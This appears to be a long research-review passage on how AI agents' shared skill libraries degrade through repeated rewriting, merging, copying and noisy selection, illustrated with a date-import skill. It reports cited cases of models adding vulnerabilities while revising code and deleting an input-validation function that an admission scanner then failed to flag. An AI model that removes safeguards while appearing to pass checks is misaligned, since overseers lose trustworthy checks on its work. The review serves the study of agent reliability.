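Python was the only kind of document that most models could edit safely, with 17 of the 19 preserving it almost perfectly. This seems to favour skills written as code, but Laban and colleagues' edits specified exactly what the model had to recover, unlike a request to improve code.

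### Repeated "improvement" of code

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of AI revision in response to open-ended requests and found higher rates of vulnerabilities in later rounds than in early ones. Models often added new vulnerabilities while fixing obvious ones, even when asked to make the code more secure. The code also looked more sophisticated after each round, which could lead developers to trust it more.

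*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) started from 24 short programs that already contained security protections. In 96 ten-round chains with GPT-4o, 43.7% ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to a scanner that looks for known patterns. The share was 52.8% when the model was told to add features and 28.6% when it was told to strengthen security. With three other models, counting only serious vulnerabilities, 4.2% to 10.5% of chains got worse. But an AI reviewer found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, at the end of 42.5% to 52.5% of those chains.

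An admission gate that rejects any revision in which a scanner finds a new vulnerability can still let weaknesses through. When Chen and colleagues tested one with GPT-5 Nano, the scanner found no new vulnerabilities in the accepted revisions, but the AI reviewer found additional hidden weaknesses in 20.8% of the chains, compared with 12.5% without the gate. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner didn't flag the change because it found no known vulnerability in the remaining code.

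Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat a passed scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger changes, but their figures give this little support, since the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the gate. With so few programs, chance could explain part of the increase. Still, the gate clearly did not reduce the hidden weaknesses, and neither did a gate that used only ordinary software tests, where the figure was 22.9%.

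A fuller system, which listed the protective parts of each program and rejected revisions that removed them, cut it to 2.1%. For the date skill, that would mean marking the day-first rule and the row count as parts no rewrite may drop without approval.

### Context collapse

A long skill can also lose nearly everything in one rewrite. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent that kept a playbook of strategies for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. A language model rewrote the whole playbook after every step. Between steps 60 and 61, the playbook shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no playbook. The researchers call this context collapse.

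The example is a single case, but it fits a wider tendency called brevity bias. Systems that repeatedly optimise instructions often converge on short, generic ones, such as an order to write unit tests that check whether methods work as expected. Different lineages would lose their specific advice in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the loss. A sudden collapse is easier to catch, since a check on file length would have stopped the rewrite at step 61.

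Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoid full rewrites by dividing the playbook into numbered entries, each with counts of how often agents found it helpful or harmful. A model proposes small additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the file. Merging this way protects the entries that an update doesn't touch, although each new entry is still a model's summary of what happened.

### Merging and summarising

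Merging gives a model more chances to drop something important. Suppose the library holds both the London skill, which reads dates as day/month/year, and its New York descendant, which reads them as month/day/year. An agent cleaning up the library sees that they are nearly identical and combines them, with a new step 2 that reads "Interpret each date in the format the file uses." An agent can't tell the format from an entry like 04/03/2026, and the merged skill no longer mentions the office that produced the file, which would have settled it.

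Experiments have found the same kind of loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that distil their experience into written lessons and procedures and keep updating them. In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 worked with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without stored lessons. It updated its lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. By the tenth pass, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to 52.6%. When it instead summarised all the puzzles together, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing.

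A set of 19 is small, but ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles gave a similar result. Average accuracy was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. More capable models with full control over what they stored also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without lessons to 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced part of the loss to models that grouped unlike problems together, and part to lessons that lost the conditions under which they applied. In a household simulation, for example, lessons about moving objects misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. To see which part of the update did the damage, they fed GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what each update could do:

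| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the full records without summarising | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting in place, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the most damaging step, recovered only 6.8 points. Also hiding the earlier entries recovered another 20, which suggests that a faulty entry does much of its harm by shaping what the model writes next. The best summaries still fell 6.6 points short of the original records, so some information is lost in the first summary. Keeping every record won't work indefinitely, though, because the records grow without limit and an agent can read only so much at once.

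Losing detail does not always do harm. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two entries from a similar household simulation through repeated summarising. One described how to use a desk lamp. Tasks with different objects supported it, and it later became a general rule that no longer listed them. The other recorded a single errand with a remote control and gradually disappeared from the text. Later experience also corrected an early mistake about why searches for an apple and a potato had failed. At its best, as in these chosen examples from one system, summarising keeps the procedure and drops the anecdotes. The date skill, however, needs to keep the detail "this file came from London", because it looks like an anecdote but is a condition.

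### A different model reads the same text

In step 5 of the date skill, the agent checks that the database gained as many rows as the file has, but the skill has no instructions for what to do if the numbers differ. One model might undo the import and ask the user for help, while another might load the file again and leave duplicates. Both models have the same text but carry out the skill differently, which makes this a copying error.

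How closely a skill and its reader can depend on each other is clear from an experiment by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*. They studied agents whose model and skill library train together. The model learns to use the library, and the system keeps changes to the library that help the current model. After training, the library may go on changing while the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o alter the skills in three ways. It reworded them without intending to change their meaning, made them incomplete, or replaced their advice with wrong advice. Four training methods on five benchmarks gave six combinations, with these success rates in percent:

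| Method and task | Original skills | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, science tasks | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, household tasks | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, web tasks | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
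| ARISE, mathematics | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

The worst alteration lowered performance by 4.9 to 12.6 points, erasing 52% to 93% of the gain from the skills. Of the three alterations, rewording did the most damage in three of the six rows. Every altered library still performed better than no skills.

Feng and colleagues explain the losses by the way the library was selected. Let J(S) be the model's success rate with library S. If training always keeps the best library out of a set of candidates, then no other candidate in that set can score higher with the final model. The library's fragility is the gap between its own score and the lowest score among its rewrites:

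Fragility = J(S*) − min J(S′)

Here S* is the finished library and S′ is any of the rewrites. The argument assumes that every rewrite was considered during training, which isn't true of any real system. The prediction held anyway, since none of the 18 altered libraries beat the original by more than chance variation. Feng and colleagues also gave the same libraries to earlier versions of each model. In five of the six combinations, at least one type of alteration did more harm as training went on.

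Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary rewriting error. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o reworded the skills, and Laban and colleagues found GPT-4o to be among the worst models at preserving documents. If it dropped some conditions, the reworded skills meant something slightly different. Still, rewording changed more individual results than chance would explain. It changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, while running the agent twice with the original skills changed 6% to 8%.

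The experiment changed the text but kept the same model reading it. In a shared library, the text more often stays the same while the model changes, as when a firm upgrades its model or a user installs a skill on another platform. The comparison with earlier versions of each model comes closest to that case. With the same household skills, SkillRL's model succeeded on 5.2% of tasks at the start of training and 88.8% at the end. But the trained model could solve 74.5% with no skills, so most of the difference reflects its general ability at the tasks rather than how it read the library.

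As in the experiment, a test result applies to a skill and a model together. If the London firm tests the date skill with one model and the New York office runs it with another, the London result is weak evidence that the skill will work in New York. Most agents have not trained with the skills they load, so they may depend less on exact wording than the agents in the experiment did. A gate that repeatedly keeps whatever works best with one model could still push a library in the same direction.

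### An unchanged skill in a changed world

Some stale skills are easy to notice. If the firm's database starts to require a time with each date, the import stops working. A supplier switching its spreadsheets to American dates is more dangerous, because the skill misreads the dates but still passes its row-count check.

A new task can have the same effect as a new interface. The agent wrote the date skill after seeing one London file, so it had no evidence that date order could vary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues produced a version of this problem by repeatedly giving a model puzzles that needed the same strategy. The model's stored lessons still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A skill's success on the cases that produced it is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on new ones.

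Independent rewrites make lineages diverge, whereas staleness breaks every copy that relies on the database's old behaviour on the day the database changes. The risk of staleness depends on time and the number of outside assumptions, not on how often anyone copies or edits the file. Suppose a skill relies on five assumptions, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given month. The chance that at least one fails within a year is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A monitor that caught 76% of changes, as the best version of Fan and colleagues' monitor did, would cut the chance of an unnoticed failure to about 25%.

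Repairing a stale skill means rewriting it again, which can introduce new errors, and an edit that passes the admission gate may still fail to restore the task. If the New York office corrects the date order, the repair should change step 2 but not the row count. A test with 04/03/2026 and a known correct answer would check the date order, which the row count can't do.

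## Who invents and who copies in a population of agents

When a supplier changes its date format, some agent has to work out the new format and repair the skill before others can copy it. This takes tokens and time, while copying takes almost none of either, so each agent does best if another one does the work. Anthropologists were modelling this problem in the 1980s, and in 2026 researchers tested it on agents that write and exchange skills.

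### Rogers's paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes a hypothetical species of inventors and copiers. Inventors put effort into finding out what works now. Copiers do whatever a random member of the previous generation did, which takes less effort but may be out of date.

Suppose a supplier uses one of two date formats. An agent that reads the dates correctly earns 100 points, and one that misreads them loses 100. Each round, there is a 20% chance that the supplier picks its format again, with both formats equally likely. An inventor spends 40 points to find out the current format, so it always nets 60. The first copier in a population of inventors spends no points and uses an answer that was right last round. That answer earns 100 points if the supplier has not picked again and zero on average if it has, so the copier averages 80 points, more than the inventors'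 60.

As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy from other copiers, and their answers get older. If a share p of the population copies, the chance that an answer is t rounds old is p^(t−1) × (1 − p). The chance that it has lasted t rounds without a fresh choice is (1 − u)^t, where u is the chance of a fresh choice in any round. Multiplying these by the value of a correct answer, b, and adding up over all ages gives

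copier's payoff = b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With b at 100 and u at 0.2, the payoffs are:

| Share of agents that copy | Inventor earns | Copier earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 37% | 60 | 72 | 64 |
| 50% | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| 62.5% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 60 | 29 | 32 |
| All | – | 0 | 0 |

In Rogers's species, natural selection favours whichever way of learning earns more points. Agents or their users could make the same choice deliberately. Either way, copying spreads until 62.5% of the population copies and everyone earns 60 points, the same as if copying were impossible. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox.

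The average payoff peaks at about 64 points, when 37% of agents copy. A firm that runs all the agents could keep the share at 37% by assigning the rest to invent. If each agent pursued its own payoff, more than 37% would copy, because at that share a copier still earns 12 points more than an inventor.

Rogers listed four things his model leaves out that might make copying worthwhile. Learners could copy successful members more often than others, favour better behaviours, improve what they copy, and consider the quality of the available information before deciding how to learn. A skill library can allow all four, since agents can see scores, choose the better skill, revise it, and test it before adopting it.

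Testing could be enough by itself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a "critical" copier, which checks what it has copied and investigates only if the check fails. Suppose every agent does this and loses 10 points for each check. Each agent starts from an answer that was right last round and has a one in ten chance of being wrong now, so it earns an average of 100 − 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 86 points. But the check has to be able to detect the error.

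Simulations that add AI systems as sources of information give similar results. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people could copy from an AI system that tracked the population's average behaviour. According to Le, the paradox persisted unless people could learn for themselves after a failed copy. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a population that could learn from several AI systems did almost no better than one made up entirely of individual learners until the simulation added orchestration, a method of choosing which system to consult.

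Le also tested how change affects language models trained partly on the output of earlier ones, using an invented world of 2,000 facts. The faster the facts changed, the more outdated answers the models gave. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights retained more knowledge when the facts stayed fixed, but kept more outdated ones when the facts changed. There is a similar trade-off in a library that keeps every old skill.

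### A tournament that copiers won

Rogers's copiers choose blindly. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd et al., 2010) reports a computer tournament held to find out how well copying can work with a better strategy. The tournament offered a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. Each simulated agent faced 100 options, a few with much higher payoffs than the rest, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent could try to discover a new option, observe what another agent was doing, or use an option it already knew. Agents received a payoff only when they used an option. They died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce.

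The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of inventing and copying would win. When Rendell and colleagues changed it to learn only by discovering options itself, it finished last among the ten finalists. Copying won even though observers learned nothing new from 53% of their observations in the first stage, mostly because they already knew the option.

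Copying worked well because agents generally used the best option they knew, so the options others observed were already filtered for quality. In simulations without this filtering, copying did poorly. Agents that load their highest-scoring skill would filter skills in the same way for anyone who copies them, provided the scores are accurate.

The winner also gave old information less weight. If an option paid w when an agent last saw it i rounds ago, the strategy estimated its present payoff as

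w(1 − u)^i + m(1 − (1 − u)^i)

where u is the estimated chance of change per round and m is the average payoff of all options. Suppose a skill scored 90 ten rounds ago, the average skill scores 50, and the chance of change is 5% per round. The estimate is then 74. An agent could use this rule to decide between a skill with an excellent but old score and one that passed a recent test with a slightly lower score.

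The strategies that ranked highest in competition earned less than lower-ranked ones when every agent in a population used the same strategy. Rendell and colleagues call this a parasitic effect, because heavy copiers profit from discoveries that other agents make. Populations of pure copiers kept their payoffs high only when copying was imperfect, because mistakes occasionally introduced new options. Agents that copy skill files exactly do not get new options this way.

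### Groups that share only part of what they know

A group whose members all copy one another can also lose the variety it needs for later discoveries. Derex and Boyd (2016) studied this with a computer task in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes 144 students, in groups of six, who combined ingredients to find a cure for a virus. The best remedies required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six students could see one another's solutions throughout. *Collective minds* explains that the other groups worked as three pairs, which swapped members twice.

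Nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex remedies, while the partly connected groups had a success rate of 58%, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the more varied solutions produced by pairs in the partly connected groups, which the students could combine after they changed partners.

Too much separation also limits accumulation. In *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), an intermediate level of fragmentation produced the most accumulation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that too many connections reduce the variety of solutions, while too few prevent people from combining them. *TerraLingua* cites a similar result, in which groups of language models innovated most when they were partly connected.

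The virus task was designed to favor separation, since its best solutions combined two lines of work. If a supplier changes its date format and one agent finds the fix, withholding it from the others only delays the repair. Separate libraries with occasional exchange make more sense for complicated skills that agents can approach in several ways.

### What agents need for their artifacts to accumulate

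In early studies of successive generations of language-model agents, such as Vallinder and Hughes's donation game and the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues, agents passed on strategies or stories. The experimenters decided how these were passed on, so the studies could not show whether agents would balance inventing and copying well.

*TerraLingua* gives agents more freedom. They have no assigned goal and live on a grid where they gather food, exchange energy, send messages, reproduce and eventually die. They can also write text artifacts that remain after they die and that other agents can modify or build on. The paper's conditions for cumulative culture are close to Mesoudi and Thornton's: accurate transmission, retention of helpful changes, and repeated refinement through improvement or recombination.

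The paper reports that the artifacts formed branching lineages and that agents divided labour and tried to govern themselves. It attributes differences between runs to particular innovations and forms of organisation. Much of the analysis comes from the AI Anthropologist, a language model that observes from outside, so these findings depend partly on its interpretation. The paper calls the lineages consistent with cumulative culture, which is a weaker claim than saying that each round of changes improved performance.

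A skill library can meet all three conditions, but the drawbacks of sharing could still outweigh the benefits, and only a comparison with agents that work alone would show this.

### One budget for searching, copying and acting

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), each agent solves its own tasks and receives rewards only for those. In each round, an agent can improve its own skills, copy from a peer or skip learning. It then chooses a skill and attempts a task. All these steps draw on one token budget, so an agent that thinks too long about whom to copy may have too few tokens left to attempt the task.

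They compare a population whose agents can copy with an equally large one whose agents cannot, after both have spent the same number of tokens:

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

J(C) is the average performance of the skills in use after the whole population has used C tokens. C includes tokens used on failed attempts and on the search behind every copied skill. That search is counted once, for the agent that made the discovery. A positive ΔJ therefore can't come from having more agents or from leaving out the tokens used to make discoveries. Performance per token would be a less reliable measure, because a population that stops searching early can look efficient without having learned any more.

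The first experiment used a bandit, a standard test in which agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, with 4,096 tokens each per round. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs varied. Jha and colleagues ran each condition in eight such environments.

They first checked that copying could help, using a simple algorithm with no language model. It estimates each option's payoff, adds a bonus for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. In the social version, the algorithm first uses the same rule to choose between relying on itself and observing a particular peer. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 more points per agent than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner.

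Three language models did not make the same use of their peers. The figures after ± are standard errors:

| Model | Social minus solo reward per round, at equal tokens | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −52% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS-20B's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. With eight environments per model, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or loss.

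When GPT-OSS-20B's agents used a copied option and had one of their own to compare it with, the copied option was better 93% of the time. But as a group, the agents soon settled on a few options and explored less than solo agents did. Qwen's social agents also ran short of tokens and completed their choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the tokens for the final choice raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 points. They also blocked observation in 15% of turns and made agents try something new, which increased the variety of options that GPT-OSS-20B agents chose. Neither change made social agents reliably better than solo agents that received the same help. With Ministral, making agents try something new helped the solo agents more than the social ones.

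Two further tests suggest when sharing is useful. In a bandit with practically unlimited options, GPT-OSS-20B's estimated gain from copying was 0.82 ± 0.47 when payoffs stayed fixed and close to zero when they changed every 10 or 25 rounds. This fits Rogers's account of outdated information, although the first estimate is very uncertain. In a scheduling task with eight ready-made skills, social agents did better than solo agents when the solo agents had to keep the skill they started with, but most of that advantage disappeared once solo agents could obtain all eight. Sharing can therefore be valuable simply because it gives agents skills they could not get otherwise.

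### Copying and revising skill files

In the second experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents write skills for IFBench, a benchmark in which every answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Each population had five agents, which started with the same skill file and learned for 49 rounds. They ran six populations per condition with each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. An agent could have a program called OpenEvolve revise a skill and score it on 100 training examples, retest a skill, observe a peer, or leave its library unchanged. Observing a peer added the skill that peer had just used, with its training score, to the agent's library. The experimenters then measured accuracy on 200 other examples, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint.

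| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent observing a peer | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Social minus solo accuracy at equal tokens, in points | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Social minus solo accuracy, averaged over the run | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Lineages in use at the end, solo | 4.83 | 5 |
| Lineages in use at the end, social | 1 | 2.33 |

Neither difference at equal tokens was statistically significant, but copying changed how the agents learned. GLM's social populations improved sooner, though the solo ones had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social populations used a third fewer learning tokens, partly because a copied skill came with a score and did not need another test on 100 examples.

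The agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS's social populations, and 57% in GLM's, had been revised, copied and then revised again. But the chains of revisions were no longer than those of agents working alone. The average final skill had been through about 3.5 revisions with GPT-OSS, compared with 3.7 for solo agents, and 5.6 with GLM, compared with 5.7. Copying took the place of some private revisions without producing longer chains, which may help explain why sharing brought no clear gain.

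GLM's agents mostly observed early, so Jha and colleagues tested whether this timing explained their faster start. They gave each agent exactly four observations, either all within the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. With GLM, spreading out the observations raised final accuracy by 2.4 points over observing early and by 3.0 ± 1.1 points over working alone. When agents observed early, 21% of the skills they copied were still the original file, compared with 4% when they spread out their observations, because peers need time to produce something worth copying.

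Simple rules for deciding when to copy also did well. One rule chose at random between revising privately and copying a particular peer, and another favoured sources with better training scores. Both used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than OpenEvolve alone and finished within about one point of its accuracy. With equal token use, GLM's agents scored 1.56 ± 0.36 points higher with the random rule than with OpenEvolve alone. Together with the bandit result, this suggests that the language models' decisions about copying were a large part of the problem.

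The experiment covers one benchmark and two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026. All agents learned from the same 100 examples, so copying a skill never gave an agent the benefit of experience with tasks it hadn't seen. Agents in London and New York see different spreadsheets and might gain more from each other, but they would also encounter more misapplied advice, as the date skill illustrates.

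Stronger models could also invent languages that weaker models copy. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien under time pressure, and every character of a message used up time. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 developed compressed new languages when they could discuss earlier rounds. Weaker models, including Qwen3-32B, did not, but they could learn an existing language by watching other agents use it.

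If skills work the same way, a few strong models could invent and many cheaper ones could copy. That would weaken Rogers's paradox, which assumes that inventing is equally hard for everyone, because an agent that can't invent gains a lot from copying. The whole population would also depend on a small number of founding skills.

### Did selection reduce the number of lineages?

The fall from about five lineages to 1 or 2.33 could mean that the best skills won, but neutral drift also removes lineages. A short calculation shows how many would disappear by chance. Suppose that each agent observes a peer at the rate in the table, picks the peer at random and always switches to that peer's skill, whatever its quality. If r is the observation rate, the chance that two agents' skills come from the same agent's skill one round earlier is

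r(1 − r)/2 + 3r²/16

The first term covers one agent copying the other, and the second covers both copying the same third agent. The result is 13.9% at GPT-OSS's observation rate and 4.0% at GLM's. On average, all five agents would share one ancestor after about 11 rounds at GPT-OSS's rate and about 40 at GLM's. After 49 rounds, drift alone would leave about 1.0 lineage with GPT-OSS and 1.3 with GLM.

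GPT-OSS's single lineage is therefore what chance would produce without selection. GLM kept more lineages than the calculation predicts, probably because the calculation assumes that agents always switch to the skills they observe. Observing a skill only adds it to an agent's library, and the agent can keep using its own. Drift would leave GLM with about 2.33 lineages if its agents switched to roughly three in ten of the skills they observed. At the same switching rate, GPT-OSS would still end with about 1.2.

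The calculation also starts with five separate lineages, whereas Jha and colleagues count a lineage only from the first revision of the shared starting file. It assumes that agents pick peers at random, but both models focused most on the peers at the top of the list, whose scores were not reliably better. Favouring a few sources for any reason makes lineages disappear faster, even if every skill is equally good.

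Selection is still possible, because agents could see training scores and may well have used them. Concentration alone is weak evidence for or against it. A better test would make the choices random while keeping the rates of observation and switching the same, then compare the number of surviving lineages.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* compares replacing agents at random with replacing them through a market. Each run began with 20 founding agents that solved arithmetic problems, and new agents received altered copies of existing agents' instructions. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived when agents were removed and copied at random. When wrong answers led to fines and possible bankruptcy, 5.1 survived, even though the market replaced fewer than half as many agents per round. When agents paid for every token they wrote, only 1.3 survived. Agents in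 that condition were replaced at about the same rate as in the random one, so the comparison shows that selection removed lineages.

Le uses neutral drift as a baseline in the same way. In simple word-counting models trained on earlier models' output, the share of rare words that survived was within 3 percentage points of what drift predicted. A larger model kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% that drift predicted, which showed that something else was restoring them. Le suspects it was the model's knowledge from its original training.

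### Why few lineages mean shared faults

The surviving skills share faults whether selection or chance removed the other lineages. Suppose each founding skill has a 10% chance of misreading dates, and its descendants inherit the fault. If five agents use skills from five independent lineages, there is a 41% chance that at least one agent misreads dates, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do, so comparing their outputs would nearly always expose the problem. If all five skills descend from one founder, the chance that any agent misreads dates falls to 10%, but if one does, they all make the same mistake and comparing their outputs won't expose it.

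An average of 0.5 of the five agents are faulty in both cases, but concentration changes how the faults are distributed. A vote among the agents would give the wrong answer less than 1% of the time with independent lineages and 10% of the time with a single one. An overseer who relies on agents to check each other therefore needs to know how many lineages they draw on, as well as how many agents there are.

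Real lineages are less independent than this. In Jha and colleagues' solo populations, five agents running on the same model revised the same starting file, so all five could have made the same mistake. But descendants can lose a fault when an agent repairs it, and two skills in one lineage may differ greatly after several revisions. The experiment counted ancestors but did not measure how many faults the skills shared.

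Losing lineages also leaves fewer alternatives when conditions change. If every date skill in a firm descends from the London version and a supplier switches to American dates, no agent has a working month-first skill for the others to copy. Some agent has to work out the format again, and if nearly all agents copy, there may be few left that work things out for themselves.

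## Choosing which skills to keep, revise and retire

A firm recovers quickly from a change of date format if its library still holds a skill for the new format. Whether the skill is still there depends on selection, meaning how the library scores skills, how many trials it requires before acting on a score, and which skills it removes. Any of these can go wrong without producing an error message.

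### Luck in the scores

Suppose a library holds 50 date-handling skills, each with a 50% chance of succeeding on any task. An agent tries each skill on 20 tasks and ranks the skills by success rate. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so on average the best of the 50 will score about 75% and the worst about 25%. If the agent promotes the top skill and deletes the bottom one, it is choosing at random, and the library undergoes neutral drift even though every choice was based on a score.

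The winning skill then succeeds on about half of its next 20 tasks, 25 percentage points below its past success rate, although neither the skill nor the outside world has changed. An overseer could easily mistake this drop for staleness and order a repair that the skill doesn't need.

More trials help, but slowly. With 100 trials each, the best of the 50 still appears to succeed about 61% of the time. If one skill has a higher true success rate, 60%, it ranks first only about 11% of the time after 20 trials each and 41% of the time after 100. Testing every skill 100 times takes 5,000 runs. Trying each skill 20 times and then retesting the top ten on 100 fresh tasks takes only 2,000. If the agent ranks the ten by their new scores alone, luck from the first round doesn't carry over into those scores.

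### Comparing a skill with no skill

A skill's success rate also depends on which tasks agents use it for. Suppose agents use one date skill on messy files, where it raises their success rate from 25% to 44%, and another on tidy files, where it lowers their success rate from 95% to 90%. Ranking the two by success rate would put the harmful skill first, at 90% against 44%. To find out what a skill contributes, an agent has to attempt the same tasks with and without it.

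*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software, with and without skills, on 84 tasks from 11 fields. Programs checked the answers. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and the skills made results worse on 16 of the tasks.

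Skills that the agents wrote themselves did not help. They lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that could run this condition, while the curated skills raised scores for the same five by 16.5 points. GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the fall, with a loss of 5.6 points, and the other four combinations lost 0.3 on average. Other papers quote the average change as either −1.3 or 0.0. The 0.0 probably comes from the original paper's abstract, which reports "no benefit on average" without a number.

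However, the agents in this experiment wrote each skill before attempting the task, with no record of what had worked, so it did not test a library built from experience. Zhang and colleagues, who defined library drift, cite the gap between self-written and curated skills as a symptom of drift. But these skills never accumulated in a shared library, so old or duplicate skills cannot explain why they failed. The experiment shows instead that these models wrote poor skills from general knowledge.

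*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that agents wrote or revised after trying a task and seeing the test results. Its 180 tasks come in families of six that share a procedure. An agent learns from three tasks in each family, then faces three harder ones with its library fixed. Gains on the harder tasks were unstable across ten models. Agents often did better with records of their earlier attempts than with skills distilled from those records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their puzzle experiments, where agents did better with full records than with summaries.

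The measured benefit of revising skills depended heavily on the choice of test tasks. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with human-written skills and revised them after failures. When it repeated the learning tasks with the finished library, it solved 51.1% of them, compared with 37.8% without skills. On the harder tasks, it solved 38.9% with or without the library. Scoring the revisions on the tasks that prompted them would therefore show a 13-point gain that did not carry over to new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9% of the harder tasks with its revised skills, compared with 35.6% without skills.

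Curated skills continued to help in a later version of *SkillsBench*, which reports an average gain of 16.6 points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software. This is close to the original gain of 16.2, but it is not a clean replication because the tasks changed along with the models. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the newer set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or environments.

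The later version also explains why some skills do harm. Some prescribe an unnecessarily heavy procedure, some replace a better approach that the agent would have chosen without them, and some direct the agent to software it can't debug. Li and colleagues suggest that skills should include their limits and a simpler fallback. A harmful skill may need a narrower description and a shorter procedure, since deleting it would also remove its benefit on the tasks where it helps.

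### How a large library hides its best skills

*SkillsBench* supplies skills chosen to suit each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all evidence on the value of skills comes from such settings, whereas an agent in ordinary use chooses from whatever its library holds. The skills in *SkillsBench* are also unusually good. Li and colleagues gave them an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

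In a large library, similar skills can crowd the right one out of an agent's search results, an effect known as skill shadowing. Suppose an agent reads the five best matches for a task, and each other skill in the library has an independent 1% chance of ranking above the right one. In a library of 200 skills, about two will do so on average, and the right skill makes the top five about 95% of the time. In a library of 1,000, about ten will rank above it, and it makes the top five only 3% of the time, even though the skill itself is just as good as before.

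Near-duplicates make the problem worse, because the top five may all be date skills, leaving no room for a skill the rest of the task needs. The agent may also load skills that match the words of a request but not its conditions.

Several experiments fit this account, although none isolates the size of the library. In the later version of *SkillsBench*, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with four or more gained 10.1, but harder tasks may come with more skills. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) enlarged a library from 200 skills to 2,000 while raising the share of deliberately damaged skills from 15% to 90%. The success rate of an agent that searched by keywords and similarity fell from 43.4% to 35.9%, while that of an agent that used a language model to rank the skills fell only from 51.0% to 49.4%. Because size and damage increased together, either could have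 caused the losses.

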